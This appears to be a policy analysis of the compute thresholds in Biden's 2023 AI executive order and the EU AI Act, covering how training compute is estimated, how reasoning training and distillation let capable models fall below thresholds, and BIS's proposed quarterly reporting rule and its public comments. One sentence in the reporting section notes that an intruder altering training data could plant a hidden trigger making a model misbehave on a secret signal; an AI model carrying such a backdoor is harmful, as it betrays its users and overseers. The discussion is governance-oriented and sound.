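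The best evidence of the White House's reasoning comes from a briefing before the order's release. Scharre, who attended, told TIME that an official said the threshold would miss current models and probably catch the next generation of leading ones. Compute estimates are consistent with that prediction. In October 2023 the most capable public model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gave a rumored figure of 2 × 10^25 operations, which is also a fifth of the threshold. With compute doubling every six months, developers would need about fourteen months to grow their training runs fivefold.

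Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary. As a measure of danger it was, since nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than at 3 × 10^25 or 10^27. But it made sense as a way to separate existing models from the next ones, and the July 2023 commitments had drawn a similar line. State Senator Scott Wiener later defended the same number in his California bill on similar grounds. According to ABC News, he wrote that it excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

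Use of the 10^26 threshold spread beyond the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal study, records support for compute thresholds from scholars, AI companies and governments. By July 2025, 10^26 was a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

### The lower figure for biology

There is even less on record about why the drafters chose 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither RAND testimony gives a separate compute figure for biology. The general reason for a lower threshold is clear enough. Heim and Koessler write that specialized biological tools take roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them. But the order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one.

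The cost argument for compute thresholds largely disappears at 10^23 operations. By Clark's assumptions, a training run of that size costs about $69,000, and a laboratory with 100 H100s could finish it in about two weeks. A university or a small drug company could cross that threshold. According to the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, only one biological model had crossed it by July 2024, so the burden was still mostly hypothetical.

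Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited biology. Researchers had much less evidence that biological models improve predictably with scale, and the quality of the data seemed to matter more. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed a different test, which would cover models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data, as well as models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. This test seems to fit the danger better, because a model trained on unpublished experiments that made a virus more transmissible is worrying at almost any size.

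Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also identified some potential gaps in the order's wording. "Biological sequence data" covers strings of DNA or protein letters, but it would be a stretch to apply the term to a model trained mainly on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The amount of compute used to train a model also doesn't show what the model is for. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, tools for designing proteins, drugs and genetic sequences make up more than half of the database. A smaller group, which Epoch AI singles out as relevant to biosecurity, predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus will spread. In its 2024 proposal, BIS left all biological models to a separate survey.

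### The European Union's 10^25

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses a threshold ten times lower. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

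The European law also allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it after considering factors such as its data and number of users. The American order had neither procedure, but it counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which Heim and Koessler consider the safer wording in case training methods change. The European law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, at least according to one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles.

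Heim and Koessler describe a choice between setting the threshold at the frontier, meaning at the size of the largest existing models, and setting it beyond the frontier. In mid-2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The European threshold applied to models such as GPT-4, while the American one applied to models that nobody had yet released. The case for starting at 10^26 is that the next models are the least understood, and that a small office can give proper attention to a handful of companies. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the European Union would regulate far more companies than it expected.

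The argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that only the developers had judged the existing models safe. GPT-4 and its competitors already showed what some researchers regarded as warning signs, and a government might want to check the developers' assurances. Existing models can also improve after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. GPT-4's training compute was only a factor of five below the American threshold, so later techniques might have made a model of its size as capable as an unenhanced model trained with 10^26 operations, without creating any new duty to report.

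Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter duties should come with higher thresholds, all else being equal. The United States and Europe did the opposite, since Europe's lower threshold covered more models and carried the heavier duties. A company that can spend $10 million on a training run has the resources to answer some questions about it, so the United States could have set its reporting threshold at 10^25 without doing much harm. It would have needed more staff to read the reports, but it would have had information about the models people were using. The 10^26 threshold was reasonable for getting advance notice of new models, which is what the official at the briefing described.

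### Four models under both tests

The compute threshold was a proxy for the definition in section 3(k), but a model often meets one and not the other. The table applies both to four hypothetical models, with costs calculated at Clark's rate of $2 an hour.

| Model | Operations | Computing cost | Above the reporting threshold? | Meets section 3(k)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | $4.4 million | No | Yes, if it is very good at a seriously dangerous task |
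| DNA model: 5 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | $83,000 | Yes | No |
| General model: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, no known danger | 1.2 × 10^26 | $83 million | Yes | No, unless tests or easy modifications reveal a danger |
| Small general model, dangerous: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | $500,000 | No | No |

The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on broad data, has a wide range of uses and has enough parameters. If its developer found that it could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it would meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the developer would still not have to report it under the interim threshold. Commerce could have closed this gap by changing the technical conditions, such as by requiring a report whenever a developer's own tests found such an ability.

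The better reading of the order is that the company had to report its DNA model, even though the model is too narrow and too small to be a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k). Section 4.2 applies the interim thresholds to "any model" above them, which includes this one, and the biological threshold would apply to almost nothing if it covered only models with broad training data. The company's lawyer could still argue that no report was due, because section 4.2 asks for information about "dual-use foundation models".

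The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had a model like the trillion-parameter one in mind when he asked, according to ABC News, what would happen if a cure for cancer needed 10^26 operations. Under section 4.2, the developer would have told the government about the training run and continued working on the cure. The report might have proved unnecessary, but nobody could have known that when training began, and preparing it would have cost little compared with $83 million of computing. Horowitz's objection is stronger against laws that impose heavier duties at the same threshold.

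Suppose a developer distilled a small model from the answers of a much larger one, and it learned to find and exploit security holes almost as well. The small model would meet neither test. It has too few parameters for section 3(k), and although its training used more than 10^23 operations, the biological threshold does not apply because its data is mostly text. The operations the larger model used to write those answers do not clearly count toward the order's total, though the European recital would include them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, told NIST that specialized tools for designing proteins and viral vectors could also help people make more dangerous weapons, and many of those tools are even smaller.

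Lowering the general threshold far enough to include a $500,000 model would also cover universities and hundreds of ordinary companies, nearly all of them harmless. Officials would have to test the models' capabilities to find a dangerous one, and by then its developer might already have published the weights.

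## Judging whether the compute threshold picks out the right models

A compute threshold can fail if it covers more models than officials can handle, leaves out dangerous ones, or depends on a total that nobody knows how to calculate. Critics raised all three objections while the order was in force, but they had little evidence because no developer had released a model known to exceed 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. The largest training runs at the time took about 100 days, so xAI probably did much of the training while section 4.2 still applied.

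### How many models crossed the threshold

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 operations to train, the European threshold, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers, seven of them American. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, the order's threshold. A later table from Epoch AI adds OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, so the group has at some point placed at least four models above that threshold. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

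Forecasters had expected faster growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment soon levels off, had about 10 by 2027.

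The known total is well below that, partly because companies have become more secretive. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for many of the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the true number could be much higher. But companies also had good reasons to put off very large runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months, while also needing chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

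A fixed threshold would still cover too many models eventually. The compute used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that matches today's largest runs will be a thousandth of their size in a little over four years. In May 2025, the largest runs already used more than a thousand times 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23. But the order was not in force long enough for this to become a problem. Even at 10^25, BIS would have dealt with about seven American companies in 2025, and it had allowed for as many as 15 at the higher threshold.

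### Estimating compute from outside

A developer can count the operations it used, but everyone else has to estimate the total from what it reveals. If a company publishes the number of parameters and the amount of data, the formula in the previous section gives a good estimate. If not, outsiders may be able to estimate the total from what they know about the chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed, that gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. The whole range is above the order's threshold.

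When a developer keeps even its chips secret, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that would match the new model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

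Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The test-score method estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, below the order's threshold, but Epoch AI's later table lists 3.8 × 10^26, well above it. The method also can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because it relies on that assumption.

### Capable models below the threshold

The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates beside its capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

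| Model | Release | Operations | Capability score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | No |
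| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly 1.2 percent of the compute. Commerce would have had trouble compelling a Chinese company to report at any threshold, so gpt-oss-120b is a better test of the order. OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download in August 2025. The model scored at least as well as GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, with about 1.3 percent of the compute. Under the order's interim threshold, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not gpt-oss-120b.

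The index measures general ability, and a model can be very good at mathematics without being much use to a terrorist. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has more direct evidence on hacking. It reported in October 2026 that the best model with open weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched the cyber capability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Training Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took only about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, though its successors may have taken much more.

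The totals are low partly because developers keep finding better designs and training methods. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates put the gain in efficiency at between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. Suppose an ability took 10^26 operations to produce when Biden signed the order. Three years later, it would have taken 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the slower rate and 6.7 × 10^23 at the faster one, which a company could have bought for about half a million dollars. These estimates describe general performance, and nobody has measured how fast the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability falls.

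A more sudden change came in late 2024, when developers learned to get much more out of reinforcement learning after pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Developers used it to make "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

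Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers for GPT-4.5. If reaching a given level of performance took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with older methods, the new methods would reach it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. A run of 3.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the order's threshold, would shrink to roughly 4 × 10^25, well below it. Something like this happened with GPT-5, which easily beat GPT-4.5 with perhaps a sixth of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by training its earlier V3 further, which added only about 6 percent to the total compute and raised the score substantially, from 133.0 to 139.7.

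Distillation is another way to make a small model more capable with little compute. When DeepSeek released R1, it published several smaller models that it had trained further on R1's output, including one with only 14 billion parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a distilled model's abilities don't depend only on its own training run. Good measurements of how much dangerous skill passes to the smaller model are harder to find than measurements of ordinary test scores.

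A user can also improve a model's results after training by having it generate more reasoning or make more attempts. The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or somewhat more in very long texts. A thousand attempts at a problem, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, would therefore take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, which is about two millionths of the training compute. Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one worked. An attacker can run a thousand candidate break-ins against a copy of the target software, but testing a thousand recipes for a pathogen would take a laboratory and a lot of time.

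*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing at the time of use could raise a model below a threshold to the level of those above it, but that the gains may be limited. Someone who gave a model like GPT-4 a hundred thousand times more computing might be unable to use most of it, because the methods plateau until researchers improve them. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that would require 10^26 training operations requires only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with extra computing while running. The paper also points out that none of the existing compute thresholds imposes any duty because of computing done after training.

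### What counts as one training run

Most of these techniques also make the total harder to define. There is little dispute about how to count the operations when a company trains one model from scratch on ordinary text, but few leading models are still made that way.

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, with 200 billion parameters in use, and has it write a trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions. The developer then trains a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens that include this synthetic data. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Writing the synthetic data took another 4 × 10^23, which would also count under the recital in the European law, for a total of 2.2 × 10^24. With or without the synthetic data, the count is far below the American threshold. If it also includes training the large model, as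 Epoch AI suggests it might, the total is slightly over 2 × 10^26, and the small model is reportable.

Counting the large model's training compute toward the small model's total makes some sense, since the small model could not have been so good without it. But it would make every student who fine-tunes a small model on a chatbot's answers responsible for a total that only the chatbot's maker knows. A better rule would have the large model's developer report the small models it derives from that model.

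Merging models raises a similar question. Developers sometimes average the weights of two models, which takes almost no computing and involves no training in the usual sense. This generally works only when both models come from the same original. If training the original took 6 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuning each version took another 10^24, adding the two models' totals gives 1.22 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Counting the shared pretraining once gives 6.2 × 10^25. The second figure makes more sense because the pretraining happened only once, but the order did not specify which method to use.

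Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pretraining, which would avoid such puzzles. That was reasonable in 2024, when later training took little compute, but reinforcement learning has made it less so. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the original models. It also cites an estimate that developers could increase such training tenfold every four months. At that rate, training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, although Epoch AI did not think the growth could continue for much more than a year.

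Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model to avoid a long list of variants. This is convenient for forecasting, but a regulator who did the same might never ask about R1, the version trained to reason. The order's compute total also left out the experiments that precede a final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even as the final training run for its main model became smaller.

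Compute can still be measured. A regulator can choose a rule for synthetic data and merged models, and a large company can keep the necessary records, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not always track their exact totals. BIS had begun this work in its 2024 proposal. But better counting rules would not have brought gpt-oss-120b above the threshold.

### The argument over compute in 2024

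In July 2024, Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company that might have faced such rules. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

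Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a first filter, which only had to select models for capability tests. The test results would determine what the developer had to do. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. Later training could improve a model, but they doubted it would let the model "leapfrog" others with many times more pretraining.

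Popular versions of the argument were less careful. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* replied that universities, startups and Chinese companies short of chips all had reason to build capable models with less compute, and that thresholds gave companies another reason to do so.

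Hooker was right about the speed of the change. The new reasoning methods appeared around September 2024, about two months after her essay, and within a year GPT-5 had overtaken models trained with several times its compute. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. So for much of that period, a company could have had the best model in the world without reaching the order's threshold.

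Developers also could no longer rely on using the most compute to take the lead. You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought xAI had tried to get ahead with Grok 4 by sheer spending. He said, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

There is less evidence that thresholds pushed developers to economize on compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the American threshold had ended, and the model's training compute was far above the European threshold. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to competition, limited time and the difficulty of applying the new methods to a very large model. Saving tens of millions of dollars is a much stronger reason to use less compute than avoiding a reporting requirement.

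Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter has held up better than their prediction about leapfrogging. A first filter can include some harmless models because a later test will clear them, but nobody re-examines the models it leaves out, which is a reason to set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler suggested that a regulator could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in later training. With that margin, the order's threshold would have been 10^25, low enough to include GPT-5. It would still have missed gpt-oss-120b and, narrowly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

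### Updating the number

Commerce had to update the threshold regularly, and Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether it was still appropriate. Commerce had not changed it by the time Trump revoked the order, almost fifteen months after Biden signed it. The delay was understandable for the first year, when no known model had come close to the threshold. By the end of 2024, Commerce had good reason to review the threshold because of the progress of reasoning models.

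Whether to raise or lower the threshold would not have been obvious. Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper chips let more companies reach any fixed amount of compute, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Regulators might want to raise the threshold to spare those companies, even though cheaper chips would not make the models safer. They might also raise it if they learned that models of a certain size are harmless, or that society had become better at coping with them.

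A threshold can also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning projected that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The roughly steady workload would help a small office. But with Grok 4 as the largest run, the cutoff would be 5 × 10^25, so GPT-5 would barely be covered, and every model below that level would be exempt because of one company's unusually large run. Developers also could not tell whether they were covered without knowing how much training compute their competitors had used. BIS could have solved that last problem by collecting the totals and publishing a new cutoff every quarter.

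Some companies internally use "effective compute", the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. It rises when methods improve, so it would correctly rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. But the result depends on the choice of older methods and performance measure. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute until researchers agreed on a standard.

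### Capability, users and spending

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, and the federal government chose a classified test of cyber capability when it tried again in 2026. But a company can't test a model it is still planning. The tests are also expensive, and a small change in a question's wording can change the result.

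Ordinary tests of general ability are easier to run, and a relative standard based on them would have picked out some of the models that the compute threshold misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers any model that outperforms all those that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the best model that had been in use for a year was OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4, so it would have counted as a frontier model despite its small training run. A developer would still have to finish a model before knowing whether it met the standard.

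Regulators could also judge a model by its number of users. The European law already considers this, and presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered businesses use it. Counting users works for harms that grow with a model's popularity, but does little about a model that helps a single customer build a weapon.

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. That figure is easier for a legislator to understand than 10^26 operations, but it has the same weakness. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of training a model to GPT-4.5's level of performance fell from $202 million to $22 million, which would have put such a model below the bill's threshold as well.

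A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would be much steadier than one based on training compute. OpenAI spent billions of dollars on research computing in both 2024 and 2025, so it would have had to report in either year, whatever the size of its latest model. The government could then ask about GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b without working out how many operations it took to train each one. The rule would also apply before training, since a company knows its budget. But it would include some large companies whose models are harmless and miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model for half a million dollars.

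## Collecting the reports from developers and data centers

Section 4.2(a) of the order required developers to report "on an ongoing basis" but set no schedule, so BIS had to decide how to collect reports from them and from the owners of large computing clusters.

### What the order asked for

Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against "sophisticated threats". Protection matters even without theft, because an intruder who can alter the training data might train the model to misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

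The developer also had to report who owned the finished weights, who possessed them, and how the weights were secured. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, as when a startup keeps its weights on a cloud provider's servers. The developer also had to submit its red-team test results and explain what it had done in response.

The owner of a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power, even if the owner had never trained a model. This applied to individuals and universities as well as companies.

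BIS could check the two kinds of report against each other. A cluster that barely met the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its owner reported no large training run for a year, BIS could reasonably ask how the chips had been used. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as running finished models for customers.

### The January 2024 survey

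Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at Stanford's Hoover Institution on January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent it out. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she told the audience that companies would have to inform the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. That was an exaggeration, since the order covered only very large training runs. She did not say what the government might do with the information.

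The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the recipients itself and did not name them in its later notice. Its press release for the quarterly rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the exercise a "pilot survey".

A comment on that rule from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, gives some idea of what the survey asked. SIIA wanted BIS to rely less on the concept of a "pause" in development or deployment and to ask instead whether a company had the right safeguards in place. It also thought the questions should better reflect the role of outside evaluators, who advise companies but can rarely declare a model fit for release. The survey apparently asked for scores on standard tests of general performance, since SIIA warned that developers could game such tests and that the field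 would soon move on to others. SIIA also wanted companies to have more room to explain their answers, which suggests that some questions were too rigid for what the companies actually did.

### A year under the quarterly rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting the reports quarterly. On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, anyone covered would have emailed BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster they were acquiring or building, including activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions about the order's subjects and anything else that bore on a model's safety and reliability or on national security.

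The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. It defined "company" to include universities and research centers.

If the rule had been in force in 2025, a developer planning to start a 100-day training run on August 1 would have had to mention it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. The table shows what could have followed. The proposal set deadlines for the developer but not for BIS, so the dates on which BIS acts are assumptions.

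| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer notifies BIS of the planned run |
| April 22 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 22 | Answers due, after 30 days |
| May 29 | BIS tells the developer that the answers are incomplete |
| June 12 | Corrected answers due, after 14 days |
| June 16 | BIS asks the developer to clarify a point |
| June 23 | Clarification due, after 7 days |
| July 15 | Next quarterly notice due |

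BIS would have had full answers more than five weeks before training began. The developer would have listed the run again in July and October. Because the run ended in November, the report due on January 15, 2026 would have been the last to include it. If the developer then did no more large runs and acquired no new clusters, it would have had to send seven quarterly emails confirming that it had nothing to report, the last due on October 15, 2027, almost two years after the run ended.

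The procedure would have worked much less well for a run that the developer had not planned well in advance. If the developer had decided on April 20 to start a 100-day run on May 1, it could have waited until July 15 to tell BIS. If BIS had then sent questions a week later, the answers would have been due on August 21, twelve days after the run ended.

### How much work the reports would have been

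BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The trade groups called the estimate far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented that a company would have to consult the staff who run its data centers, train its models and test them, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers for each of these groups.

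The figure of 333 hours is closer to the minimum BIS expected of any company, though the Chamber read it as the maximum. If only five companies had to report, the same 5,000-hour total would average 1,000 hours each.

The trade groups are probably right that BIS underestimated the work, but the expense would still have been small for companies of this size. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million. If the work took ten times as long, each of 15 companies would have spent about $670,000 a year, or 1 percent of Clark's estimate for the cost of renting chips for a single run of 10^26 operations. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, also called the cost minimal compared with that of developing large models. SIIA worried about startups, but BIS expected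 the rule to cover only "well-resourced technology companies."

The companies had a better complaint about clusters they had already reported. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked whether the owner of such a cluster would have to describe it in full again every quarter. In its explanation of the rule, BIS had promised that a company with no changes could just confirm that nothing had changed. BIS could have put this in the regulation with one more sentence, but the text provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activity at all.

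### Slower reports or faster ones

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, with only 50 comments, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen. The Chamber wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted annual or half-yearly ones, and CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

Some AI safety groups feared that even quarterly reports would miss some developments. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, proposed that companies notify BIS promptly, for example within a business week, if they unexpectedly decided on a reportable run. Without such a rule, it thought, companies would have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, Chaudhry (2024) asked for notice within a week whenever a model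 showed a dangerous ability its developer had not expected.

Both sides could have accepted half-yearly reports. SIIA and CCIA were willing to, and MIRI, which thought quarterly reports about right, objected only to intervals longer than six months. Since each notice covered the next six months, a half-yearly schedule would have left no gap for planned runs. Adding a prompt notice for unplanned runs would have given BIS earlier warning than its own quarterly proposal, with half the routine paperwork. An annual report would have been much worse, because a company could plan, train and release a model between one report and the next.

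### What else people wanted BIS to ask

Several groups wanted BIS to collect more. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide a rare dangerous answer. A model that gives useless advice on growing a pathogen in 99 attempts and a working method in the hundredth would still have a reassuring average score. He also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial interest in the company, since failing to find a danger means little if none of the testers knew virology.

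METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supported the rule in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) but found weaknesses in the drafting. BIS had asked for test results on four dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, in its explanation of the rule, but left all four out of the regulation itself. The regulation also asked how companies had acted to "improve performance" on red-team tests. METR pointed out that if a model performs better on a test of how well it helps someone build a weapon, it is more dangerous.

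Chaudhry and the think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, both asked for a way for a company's employees to contact BIS directly. An employee might know that a report was misleading, or disagree with how managers had interpreted an ambiguous test.

MIRI's list was the longest. It included how much of each cluster's time went to training, who had recently left a company, what new training methods its researchers were exploring, and how quickly the company could shut down a data center. MIRI mentioned a fire at a French data center where cutting the electricity took three hours. It also hoped the information would help to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", which section 705 of the DPA gave BIS no power to do. Some of the rule's supporters did see reporting as preparation for stronger controls, as its critics suspected.

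### Volunteers and plans

Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked what would happen to an American programmer who contributed in their spare time to an open-source AI project that later crossed the threshold. The programmer might not know who had started the project or what the other contributors planned. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) raised a similar problem with the questions on "ownership and possession", which suit a company that keeps its weights private better than a project whose contributors live in a dozen countries. If the weights are public, everyone who has downloaded them possesses them, and asking how the developer prevents their theft makes little sense.

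Volunteers were unlikely to have to report at 10^26 operations, because someone would have had to pay about $69 million for the computing, and that person or company was the obvious one to ask. But the rule's definition of a covered person included individuals, and BIS could have excluded ordinary contributors without losing anything.

Mozilla also asked when a training run counts as planned. An engineer may propose a huge run months before anyone approves the budget. BIS did not define "planned", although it defined "knowledge", a word that appears nowhere else in the regulation. It might have worked to count a run as planned once the company had approved the money or reserved the chips.

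### One office with everyone's secrets

A foreign spy could have learned from the reports where the largest American computing clusters were, how the companies guarded their model weights, and which models had done well on tests of dangerous abilities. A spy would have to break into each company to get all of this directly, but BIS proposed to gather it in one place. It also proposed to have companies send their notices by email, although Chinese hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email account in 2023.

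SIIA noted that people often encrypt an attachment and then send the password to the same inbox in a second email, which is unsafe because anyone who can read the inbox gets both. It suggested a secure portal like the one already in use at the government's cybersecurity agency. METR suggested end-to-end encryption, in which BIS would publish a key that anyone could use to encrypt a message, but only authorized staff could decrypt it. Either system would have cost little compared with the damage from a leak.

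The DPA did protect the reports from publication, though not from hackers. Section 705 forbids the government to publish or disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense, and BIS promised to keep everything it received confidential. CCIA and the Chamber still wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The reports were probably exempt already, because that act exempts records that certain other laws require agencies to withhold, but saying so in the rule would have done no harm.

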